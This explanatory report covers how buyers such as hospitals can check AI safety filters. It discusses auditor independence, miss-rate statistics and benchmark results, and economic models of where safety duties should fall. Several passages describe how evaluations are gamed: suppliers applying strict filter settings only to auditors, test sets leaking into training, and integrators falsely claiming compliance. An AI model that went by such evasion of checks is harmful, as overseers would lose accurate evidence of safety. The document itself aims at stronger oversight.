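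Even on Delve's account, the audited company picks the auditor, either directly or from a list kept by Delve, which the company pays. Auditors on that list have a reason to please Delve as well as the client. The independent, licensed auditors in Delve's reply would therefore have been in roughly the same position as Gujarat's certified auditors under the old system. Their reports could still be true, but their licences alone don't show that they are.

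A hospital that receives a SOC 2 report can ask who did the audit, who paid, and when the testing took place. Mondaq adds that reports of "zero incidents" across dozens of organisations deserve scrutiny. A single hospital would rarely see that pattern, because it receives only its own suppliers' reports. To find it, somebody would have to collect and compare many reports, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

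### What would settle the question

An experiment on AI audits could resemble the one in Gujarat. One group of companies would choose and pay their own auditors, while another would be randomly assigned auditors paid from a central fund. Independent teams would back-check a sample of audits in both groups, using planted faults where there was nothing simple to measure. The useful result would be the share of passing reports in each group that the back-checks contradicted.

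There are too few developers of the most capable models for such a trial, but there are plenty of integrators. If false passes were as common as in Gujarat, 29% in one group and 5% in the other, about 40 back-checked audits in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. A smaller gap would need many more. Further groups could get only random assignment, or only back-checks, to show which part reduces false passes. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate for their simplest audit, back-checking one audit in five at full cost would add $60,000 to $120,000 to the average cost of an audit.

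The 200 hospitals that might share the cost of a model audit could also act as the central fund. They would want accurate reports more than the supplier does, and they could refuse to buy from suppliers that wouldn't accept an assigned auditor. Companies would object to publishing the details of back-checks, some of which would help attackers, so the fund could publish only a score for each auditor. In Gujarat, after the first year, the regulator received only summaries of accuracy, which weren't detailed enough to penalise particular plants.

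If the back-checks contradicted the chosen auditors about as rarely as the assigned ones, hospitals could reasonably rely on ordinary audits and save the money. Until someone makes that comparison, a buyer has more reason to trust a report if the supplier did not choose the auditor.

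## Does a safeguard that runs also work?

An honest auditor or a valid attestation can show that a particular filter ran on every call, but the filter may still let through much of what it should stop. Jin and colleagues could prove that their guardrail ran, but it missed almost half of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe.

A contract or an attestation doesn't measure how often a filter fails, and a model provider that runs its own filter may not publish the failure rate. An auditor could measure it. A hospital with only ordinary access to the product could also measure it by sending requests whose right answers it already knows.

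### What a clean run of tests supports

Suppose the hospital sends n prohibited requests and the filter blocks them all. If the filter's true miss rate is m and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − m)^n. With 95% confidence, the hospital can rule out any miss rate that would make this chance less than 5%. Solving (1 − m)^n = 0.05 gives m ≈ 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

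So 300 tests without a miss support the claim that the filter misses under 1% of prohibited requests, and 3,000 support a claim of under 0.1%. The fifty prohibited requests suggested earlier would support only a claim of under 6%, which is enough to show that the filter does something. A single miss in 300 tests raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

Tests that reword the same request may not be independent. Suppose the hospital tries thirty rewordings of each of ten requests. If a filter that catches one wording of a request catches them all, those 300 tests amount to only ten, and ten tests without a miss rule out only miss rates above 26%. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), an independent comparison of filters, uses wider margins of error for this reason where its test cases are variants of the same requests.

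### Whether the filter is always on

A good filter may also be off some of the time, as Microsoft's is when it cannot finish in time. Suppose a filter is off for 5% of traffic. The chance that 50 hidden test cases all meet a working filter is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the test has about a 92% chance of finding the gap. If the filter is off for only 1% of traffic, 50 cases find the gap about 40% of the time, and the hospital would need about 300 for a 95% chance of finding it.

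This assumes that the gaps are scattered evenly. Five percent of a month is a day and a half. If the filter is off for a single stretch of that length, 50 tests on one afternoon will probably miss it. Sixty tests spread over the month at two a day would hit it about three times.

To find out whether the filter is on, the hospital should send blatant requests that the filter has always caught before, so that a miss almost certainly means it didn't run. To estimate the miss rate, it needs requests as varied and ambiguous as the real ones. If it used only blatant requests, it would overestimate how good the filter was.

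### A million calls

Prohibited requests are usually rare, so even a good filter raises mostly false alarms. If 100 of a million calls are prohibited, a filter that misses 10% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will catch 90 prohibited calls and flag 9,999 permitted ones. Under 1% of its flags are correct.

This filter gives the right verdict on about 99% of calls. A filter that never flagged anything would be right on 99.99% of them, so a buyer learns very little from a supplier's claim of "99% accuracy".

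Someone has to review the flags. At three minutes per flag and $40 an hour, this takes 504 hours and costs about $20,000, or $224 for each prohibited call caught. If the intermediary loosens the threshold so that the miss rate rises to 40% and the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1%, the filter catches 60 prohibited calls and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Review then takes 53 hours, and the intermediary saves about $18,000. At a million calls a month, that comes to $217,000 a year, slightly more than the $200,000 that made neglect tempting in the first example.

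The looser filter also looks better to everyone who uses it, because complaints about wrongly flagged requests fall by 90% and the share of flags that are correct rises from 0.9% to 5.7%. The 30 extra misses go unnoticed unless somebody tests for them. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that filter thresholds often reduce detection to make flags more reliable.

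Loosening the filter can be reasonable, since 9,999 interrupted requests burden doctors and patients. But the intermediary could also reduce that burden by sending only the flagged calls to a slower, more accurate model. If that model cleared 95% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real cases, reviewers would have about 585 flags to read, about 85 of them real. A principal who is told that reviewing flags costs too much can reasonably ask why the supplier doesn't do this.

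### What independent testers measured

Waibl and colleagues tested 33 systems from 17 developers. Some were purpose-built filters, and others were general language models that the testers instructed to act as filters. The test set for undisguised harmful content had 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless requests, and a matching set of answers. Selected results show how much the systems differ.

| Filter | Harmful requests detected | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful answers detected | Harmless answers flagged |
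|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting (Alibaba) | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, a general model (OpenAI) | 93.5% | 0.3% | 94.6% | 0.2% |
| Lakera Guard (Lakera) | 89.6% | 20.3% | 93.9% | 14.0% |
| omni-moderation (OpenAI) | 74.1% | 2.3% | 69.9% | 0.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 70.4% | 2.0% | 82.3% | 2.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B (Google) | 18.3% | 0.0% | 18.0% | 0.0% |

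A hospital that learned only that its tool "has a filter" could have any of these. Part of the spread probably comes from definitions, because suppliers build filters for different lists of harms. Microsoft's filter has four main categories, while this test had eleven, including privacy and cyberattacks. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) illustrates how much definitions matter, with three open filters labelling between 3,921 and 10,800 of the same 257,210 sentences unsafe. A hospital and its supplier have to agree on which test cases the filter should catch before the hospital can count misses.

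How well a safeguard works also depends on its settings. Qwen3Guard labels text safe, unsafe or controversial. It detected 94.9% of harmful requests when the testers counted "controversial" as harmful, and 82.3% when they didn't. An integrator could switch from the first setting to the second in a minute, which would more than triple the miss rate.

The zeros in the table are only weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. The testers estimate that a clean result on 300 harmless requests is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 1.3%. In the example of a million calls, under 1% of flags are real if the false-alarm rate is 1%, and nearly half are real if it is 0.01%. A test of 300 requests can't distinguish those two rates. The hospital can get a better estimate from its own traffic without further testing. Nearly all of that traffic is permitted, so the share of calls that the filter flags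 sets an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. If the filter flags 0.02% of calls, the false-alarm rate is at most about 0.02%.

Suppliers' own comparisons need some care. Waibl and colleagues point out that Guardrails AI, which sells filters, publishes an index of 24 systems in which its own products top most categories. The rankings may be accurate, but the company chose the tests. A supplier can also mislead by quoting a true detection rate without the false-alarm rate. When the testers included harmless requests worded to resemble attacks, Lakera Guard detected 95.3% of the harmful requests but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones.

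None of these systems was handling real customers' traffic. The best outside measurement of a live commercial filter is of one that screens people's messages rather than an AI system's. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, the tool that streamers on the video platform Twitch use to filter live chat. They created streams that only they could see and sent hateful and harmless messages from four research collections. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages (between 6% and 41%, depending on the collection) and blocked 16% of the harmless ones.

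In its guidelines, Twitch promises a platform without hatred and also allows sensitive words when the speaker clearly means them in an empowering way. Its AutoMod filter blocked 89.5% of a set of educational or empowering messages at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest.

Shukla and colleagues then took 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had missed and put a slur in each. AutoMod caught all 110. By the rule of three, that result alone would support a miss rate under 3%. This estimate would be correct for messages with slurs but far too low for hate speech in general, since AutoMod missed 78% of all the hateful messages.

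### How good test results mislead

A supplier that knows which requests are tests can treat them differently, for example by applying a strict setting to the auditor's account and a loose one to everyone else. A filter can also do better on tests than in use without any intent to cheat, if public test cases end up in its training data. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that the open filter protectai-v2 had a perfect score on a test set that overlapped with public data and a score of zero on 200 examples that were new to it. The new examples may have been requests of a kind the filter wasn't built to flag, so the zero probably overstates the problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares ten open filters on public and new prompts. Qwen3Guard scored 57.2 percentage points lower on the new prompts, while the steadiest filter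 lost about 6.5 points. The study suggests that public tests may have leaked into training.

Waibl and colleagues found a subtler leak in their own work. Ministral 3B, a small general model from the French company Mistral, detected about 97% of harmful requests on the first run, easily the best result. But they had generated some of those requests with another Mistral model. After they reworded them with an unrelated model, Ministral's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. A hospital that uses a language model to help write its tests should therefore avoid one from the same family as the model it is testing.

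Test cases can also differ from live use by accident. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make evaluation results informative outside the settings tested. Many tests consist of single requests. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a paper published on November 13, 2026, that such tests may not reveal how models behave as a conversation develops. Some of the teddy bear's bad answers came only in long conversations, so a tester who sent it 3,000 separate questions might have missed them. Waibl and colleagues did not test long conversations either.

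Determined attackers get past filters that do well on ordinary requests, so a low miss rate on those requests is weak evidence that a filter will stop such attackers.

Test results also go out of date, and commercial filters may give little warning of a change. *Poly-Guard* (2025) notes that Microsoft's and Amazon's filters give verdicts without confidence scores, so a customer can't see borderline cases drifting towards the threshold. Repeating a fixed set of tests, as suggested earlier for the summaries, would help detect a change. If a host moved Qwen3Guard from the strict setting to the loose one, a hospital with 100 fixed test cases would see its misses rise from about 5 to about 18. The hospital would also need new cases each time, in case the supplier had learned the old ones.

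### Official guidance

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a process for developers. They should state what their safeguards must prevent and whom they must stop, list the safeguards, gather evidence that these are sufficient, and plan regular retests. They should then decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The institute recommends that third parties gather some of the evidence or assess it.

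A hospital can start by turning its rules for staff into requirements for the filter. For example, "Staff may not use the tool to look up celebrities' records" could become "The filter must block requests for records of patients not in the user's care." A tester can check this requirement, provided that the filter can find out who is in whose care. The developer still chooses how many misses are acceptable. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that developers should set thresholds and tie them to decisions about release.

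Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at the institute, worked through how a developer might show that its safeguards work in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. In their example, the developer measures how long skilled testers take to get prohibited requests answered, which is a better measure than a miss rate when the danger is a persistent attacker. A model then converts that time into an estimate of how many would-be attackers the safeguards deter. The developer keeps testing after release and has to correct the deployment within about a month if the estimated risk approaches its limit.

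Clymer and colleagues' argument holds only under the conditions they list. The test requests must represent what real users would ask, and the safeguards in the test must be no stronger than the deployed ones. The model must behave in the test as it does in use, and the safeguards must stay in place for the whole deployment. The hypothetical developer runs its own safeguards, so it can meet the last condition itself. In the hospital's chain, even if the developer did everything Clymer and colleagues recommend, the integrator could loosen the filter the following week.

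There is less official advice on checking safeguards after release. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from NIST, the US federal standards agency, is also written for developers. NIST (2026) drew on three workshops to review how deployed AI systems are monitored, and found repeated calls for guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring.

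Governments face some of the same limits as the hospital. The AI Security Institute tests new models and their safeguards before release, but under voluntary agreements. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the UK's AI minister confirmed in October 2026 that the institute was testing the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A month earlier, there had been reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers. The minister said anyone relying on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

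### What would settle the question

Reading a random sample of the calls that a filter let through in live use is enough to measure common errors but not rare ones. At the rate Asgari's team found, 1,000 sentences of AI-written notes would contain about 15 with invented content. But in the example of a million calls, the filter lets through 989,911, of which 10 are prohibited, so a reader who sampled 1,000 would have about a 1% chance of finding even one.

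When the cases a safeguard should catch are rare, the principal has to plant its own. A hospital could send ten hidden test requests a day through ordinary staff accounts, at varying times and in the style its doctors use. Five days of testing would produce 50 cases, usually enough to expose a filter that is off for 5% of traffic. A month would produce 300, enough to support a claim that the filter misses under 1% of such requests, if it caught them all. The requests should contain no real patient data, and the answers should do no harm if the filter misses.

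If two hundred hospitals that used the same host each sent 15 cases a month, they would together have 3,000 cases. That would be enough to support a claim that the host's filter has a miss rate under 0.1%, provided their integrators had all chosen the same settings. Any hospital with unusually many misses would have reason to ask its integrator why.

The supplier has to agree to be tested without learning which requests are tests. Shukla and colleagues had no such agreement with Twitch, which kept banning their accounts, probably because of its fraud protections, so they had to create 30. A hospital could give its supplier a hash of the test list in advance and reveal the list at the end of the month. The supplier could then confirm that the suspicious requests were tests and that the hospital hadn't changed the list after seeing the results. An upstream principal usually can't do any of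 this. Anthropic, for example, had no way to send requests to a filter inside the Pentagon's classified systems.

Suppliers could also publish their miss rates. To be useful, each rate would need to come with the filter's version and settings, the date, the number and type of test cases, and the false-alarm rate on the same traffic. Customers or an independent body could then run hidden tests to check whether the published rates held in live use. If they did for several suppliers over a year or more, a hospital could rely on the published rates and test only occasionally. If the gap between published and live rates were anything like the one between Twitch's promises and AutoMod's results, the hospital would have to keep running its own tests.

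## Does a duty on one firm make the others do less?

If a hospital tests its summarising tool every month and makes the integrator pay for failures, the integrator has a reason to try harder. The model provider may then do less, because the integrator has to meet the required standard however little the provider does. This is a problem mainly for the second view, which puts the duty on the firm closest to the use. If the provider cuts back by more than the integrator adds, the tool ends up less safe than if the hospital had demanded nothing. Two recent economic models differ on whether this happens.

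### A game between a provider and an integrator

Laufer and colleagues (PNAS, July 2026) analyze a game between a provider that builds a general-purpose model and an integrator that adapts it. The full game covers both safety and performance, but a simpler version in their 2025 draft, with safety alone, shows the mechanism.

The provider raises safety from zero to b0, and the integrator then raises it to b1. Buyers pay more for a safer product, so sales bring in r × b1, which the two firms share. Each firm's cost is proportional to the square of the safety it adds: c0 × b0² for the provider and c1 × (b1 − b0)² for the integrator.

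Suppose that r is 2, the firms share revenue equally, and both cost constants are 1. Each firm then receives b1 in revenue, so

provider's profit = b1 − b0²

integrator's profit = b1 − (b1 − b0)².

The integrator moves last. Each extra unit of safety earns it 1, and the cost of the next unit is twice what it has already added, so it adds 0.5 no matter how much the provider added. The provider expects this and, with the same returns and costs, also adds 0.5. Total safety is 1.0, and each firm earns 0.75 after costs.

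Now a regulator requires the finished product to reach at least 0.9 and makes the integrator alone responsible. The market already delivers 1.0 without the rule, but the rule lowers safety to 0.9 because the provider can now invest nothing. The integrator then has to supply all 0.9 itself at a cost of 0.81, which leaves it a profit of 0.09, still better than abandoning the product. The provider loses 0.1 in revenue but saves 0.25 in costs, so its profit rises.

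| Minimum safety required | Provider's level (b0) | Final safety (b1) | Provider earns | Integrator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 from the integrator | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1.2 from the integrator | 0.10 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 0.00 |
| 0.55 from the provider, 1.1 from the integrator | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With these numbers, a floor on the integrator alone lowers safety only if it lies between 0.75 and 1.0. Below 0.75, the provider would lose more revenue than it saved. At 1.0 or above, the floor at least matches the level the market reached without it.

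The provider does less over a much wider range of floors, though. It invests less than the 0.5 it would have chosen freely whenever the floor on the integrator is between 0.75 and about 1.87. Under the higher floors in that range, it does just enough to stop the integrator from quitting, which leaves the integrator no profit. A duty on one firm can therefore make the other do less even when the product gets safer. The hospital may not mind, but an integrator without profit has little money for anything the rule doesn't require.

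### Why duties on both firms can help both

In the last row of the table, both firms earn more than they did without rules. Each firm pays the whole cost of the safety it adds but receives only half of the extra revenue, so without rules both add too little for their joint benefit. They would gain by agreeing to do more, but neither could rely on the other to keep the agreement. Once the provider had gone to 0.55, the integrator would stop at 1.05 unless a rule required 1.1. Laufer and colleagues call such a rule a commitment device because it makes the promise binding. In this example, the most profitable floors for both firms are 1.0 for the provider and 2.0 for the integrator. Safety would double and each firm would earn 1.0.

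A small duty on the provider would not stop safety from falling. If the integrator had to reach 0.9 and the provider only 0.1, the provider would do the minimum and safety would fall to 0.9. The provider's minimum would have to be about 0.39 before it went back to investing 0.5.

These figures are an illustration with the revenue shares fixed in advance. In the 2025 draft, the firms bargain over the shares after they learn the rules and before they invest. The PNAS version fixes the shares first and then checks whether bargaining removes the effect. It doesn't, but it can make the provider cut its investment by less. If the two firms in the example chose the split that maximised their joint profit under the 0.9 floor, the provider would take about 89% of the revenue and invest 0.45. Safety would still end at 0.9. The integrator would make no profit, so a real one would presumably insist on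 a better split.

Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game with costs of this kind, at least one floor on the integrator backfires by reducing safety, provided that the firms would have invested in both safety and performance without rules. When they simulated a game with bargaining, the floors that backfired covered a narrow range and reduced safety only modestly, while the floors that helped both firms covered a wider range. They don't claim to have measured the effect of any actual law.

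### A model in which the provider doesn't cut back

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with it over a fee, does further safety training of its own, and competes for customers. Accidents cost the firms money but not the provider, which gains from safety only because a safer model brings a higher fee.

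Tsoy finds that a minimum standard for the downstream firms never reduces the provider's investment, and that a standard above what the market already delivers makes the product safer. If the provider did less, each firm would have to do more to comply and would pay less for the model. Suppose the provider skips work that then costs one firm $10,000, and its bargaining power gets it 40% of any gain from the deal. The provider would then lose $4,000 in fees from that firm, and similar amounts from the others.

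The provider may still invest too little. Suppose that $1 million of safety training would save ten integrators $300,000 each, for a net gain to the industry of $2 million. If the provider can recover only 20% of the savings through fees, it would get $600,000, so it doesn't do the training. The integrators would be willing to pay for it together, but each negotiates with the provider separately.

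In Tsoy's model, a duty on the provider does make integrators do less. Suppose each integrator wants 100 units of safety in total, and the provider supplies 30, so the integrator adds 70. If a law makes the provider supply 50, the integrator adds 50 and the total stays at 100. The law improves safety only if it requires more than 100 from the provider. In the game between two firms, by contrast, the integrator adds 0.5 to whatever the provider has done, so raising the provider's minimum raises the product's safety by the same amount.

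### Which assumptions produce the difference

Tsoy attributes the absence of a backfire to including competition and bargaining, and says Laufer and colleagues do not model these directly. The firms in Laufer and colleagues' model do bargain, but only before the provider invests. The timing seems to matter. Once the shares are settled, the provider can leave work to the integrator without being paid less per sale. In Tsoy's model, the firms negotiate the fee after seeing what the provider did.

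Changing only the payment in the worked example makes the backfire disappear. Suppose the integrator keeps all the sales revenue and pays the provider a flat fee. They agree on the fee after the provider finishes its work, and set it to split the integrator's expected profit equally. The provider still invests 0.5. The integrator adds 1.0, because it now keeps all the revenue from each extra unit, and safety reaches 1.5. A floor of 0.9 on the integrator changes nothing. A floor of 1.7 leads the provider to invest slightly more, about 0.57, because its extra investment lowers the integrator's costs and so raises the fee. This version has no competition between integrators, so competition is probably not what removes the backfire.

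A small integrator usually buys a model at a published price per token, which matches neither payment scheme. That price doesn't fall when the integrator has extra compliance work. The provider's income still rises with the product's sales, so in this respect the arrangement is closer to the fixed revenue share. An integrator that can switch providers has some protection, because a provider that leaves too much work to its customers may lose them. Laufer and colleagues suggest that competition between providers could reduce the backfire for this reason. In Tsoy's sketch of a market with several providers, however, competition lowers fees but leaves safety investment unchanged.

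The models also differ on whether one firm's safety work replaces the other's. Tsoy assumes that the more safety training a model has had, the less another round achieves. In the two-firm game, the integrator's first steps cost little and earn the same revenue however much the provider has done. Tsoy's assumption suits two firms that both train the model to refuse the same requests. The two-firm game suits a hospital tool better if the provider trains the model and the integrator has doctors check its summaries.

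### Safety that nobody can check

Both models assume that the regulator can tell how safe the product is and penalise any firm that falls short. Tsoy states this explicitly, as perfect enforcement backed by audits and large fines. It is a big assumption for safeguards, because a filter's miss rate is hard to observe and a supplier can falsely claim to have met a standard.

In the worked example, the provider's withdrawal gives the integrator a reason to lie. Under the 0.9 floor, an honest integrator earns 0.09. If it claimed to comply but added only its preferred 0.5, it would earn 0.25, even if buyers paid only for the safety they actually got. Safety would then be 0.5, half the level with no rule. Safety falls this far only if the provider believes the integrator will comply. If it expected the integrator to cheat, it would invest 0.5 as before.

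The integrator gains much less by lying when both firms have duties. With floors of 0.55 and 1.1, an integrator that stopped at 1.05 would earn 0.8000, while an honest one would earn 0.7975. Even a small chance of a modest penalty would outweigh the difference. This is another reason for a principal who can't check much to prefer moderate duties on both firms to a heavy duty on one.

Poor visibility also makes the backfire less likely, because a rule can't reduce safety investment that firms weren't making, and they have little reason to make it unless buyers reward safety. Laufer and colleagues note that if the firms would have invested only in performance without rules, no floor can backfire. Doctors at least sometimes notice invented symptoms in a summary, so a provider gains something by avoiding them and might do less of that work if integrators took on the duty. Hardly any customers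 notice whether someone reviews the logs for misuse, so for that kind of safeguard, neglect is the bigger worry, whoever has the duty.

Tsoy finds a similar result for liability. If a regulator moves part of the integrators' existing liability to the provider, safety spending and profits stay the same, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees. But this result assumes that the provider and each integrator agree on the integrator's safety spending when they set the fee. A provider that can't see what its customers spend can't enforce such an agreement.

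Neither model deals properly with catastrophic harm. Tsoy considers only smaller errors that more training data steadily reduces. Laufer and colleagues combine the likelihood and severity of all harms into one number and add up the two firms' contributions to it, but some contributions can't substitute for others. A hospital's careful doctors can make up for a model that sometimes invents symptoms, but not for one that helps a stranger elsewhere design a pathogen. If a duty on integrators led a provider to do less to prevent that, no integrator could fill the gap. A provider also has little reason to weigh a harm so large that it couldn't pay for it.

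### Evidence from beef and bank transfers

Laufer, writing in Fast Company Middle East, compares the problem to a law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers, who might then relax their own checks. The PNAS paper draws another analogy, to Amazon, which sets policies that put its delivery contractors under pressure but denies liability when they crash. This fits the idea that a duty on one firm makes others do less, but nobody has shown that Amazon spent less on safety because the contractors carried the responsibility.

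Beef production is a real example of upstream firms doing too little. Some strains of E. coli live harmlessly in cattle but can make people who eat the meat seriously ill. KCUR (2015), a public radio station in Kansas City, reported that vaccinating cattle against these strains cost $8 to $15 a head and worked better than the feed additive some feedlots already used. Feedlots, which fatten cattle for slaughter, would not pay for the vaccine unless they earned more for vaccinated animals, and the big meatpackers, who already spent millions on the problem, would not pay a premium. Kansas State University (2015) expected little use of the vaccine unless packers or retailers passed some of their savings back to the feedlots.

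The feedlot case is evidence against relying on prices to prevent a backfire. In Tsoy's model, a supplier that makes its customers' work easier earns a higher fee, but the feedlots had a measure that made the packers' work easier and the packers wouldn't pay for it. The case is not itself a backfire, because the feedlots didn't cut back in response to a new duty on the packers.

The best evidence on a change in duties comes from British banking. In an authorised push payment scam, a fraudster persuades someone to send money to an account the fraudster controls. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, which was a new liability for receiving firms.

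Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that firms had strengthened their controls on both outgoing and incoming payments. In the first year of the rule, the value of APP scams was about 21%, or £73 million a year, lower than in 2023. It fell most at the firms that had the highest fraud rates before the rule.

The sending banks tightened their controls, although they had some reason to relax them. Many had already joined a voluntary code whose members, Frontier Economics reports, refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023. Under the new rule, they could recover half of each required refund from the receiving firm, so a scam they failed to stop probably cost them less than before.

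The reimbursement rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group. Other measures also overlapped with it, including a law that gave banks more time to hold suspicious payments. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* attributes the fall to the rule. Frontier Economics, which the regulator commissioned, more cautiously calls the rule a key driver. It also warns that some fraud may have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges.

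The British rule put duties on both firms, so it resembles the last row of the table and can't show what happens when only one firm has a duty. The social media platforms where many of these scams begin would be a closer parallel to a model provider, because they don't share the cost of refunds. A study of whether they policed fraud less once the banks had to pay would be a much better test. Scams are also easier to count than unsafe outputs, because victims eventually notice that their money is gone.

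### Measuring providers before the rules change

The EU AI Act will soon provide a chance to test the models on AI. Its requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, fall mainly on the firms that build on an AI model. These requirements were postponed, and the first now start in December 2027.

Testers could send the same problematic hiring requests directly to each major model before and after December 2027, with the provider's own safeguards on and no integrator involved. With 1,000 requests each time, a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 8% would be statistically significant. Models change quickly for other reasons, so the testers would also need to send requests about uses that the new requirements don't yet cover, for comparison. If the provider's safeguards got worse for hiring, or improved less than for the other uses, that would support Laufer and colleagues.

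A finding of no difference would be harder to interpret. A provider trains one model for customers worldwide and may not adjust it for European recruiters, but it might still respond to a duty that covered most of its market. The testers could learn more by also asking integrators what they pay. Tsoy's explanation holds only if providers that leave more compliance work to their customers earn less from them, through lower fees or lost business. If integrators pay the published price regardless and rarely switch providers, the main reason to expect providers to keep up their effort is gone.

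The first round of tests has to happen before December 2027, because outsiders cannot test a hosted model after its provider replaces it.
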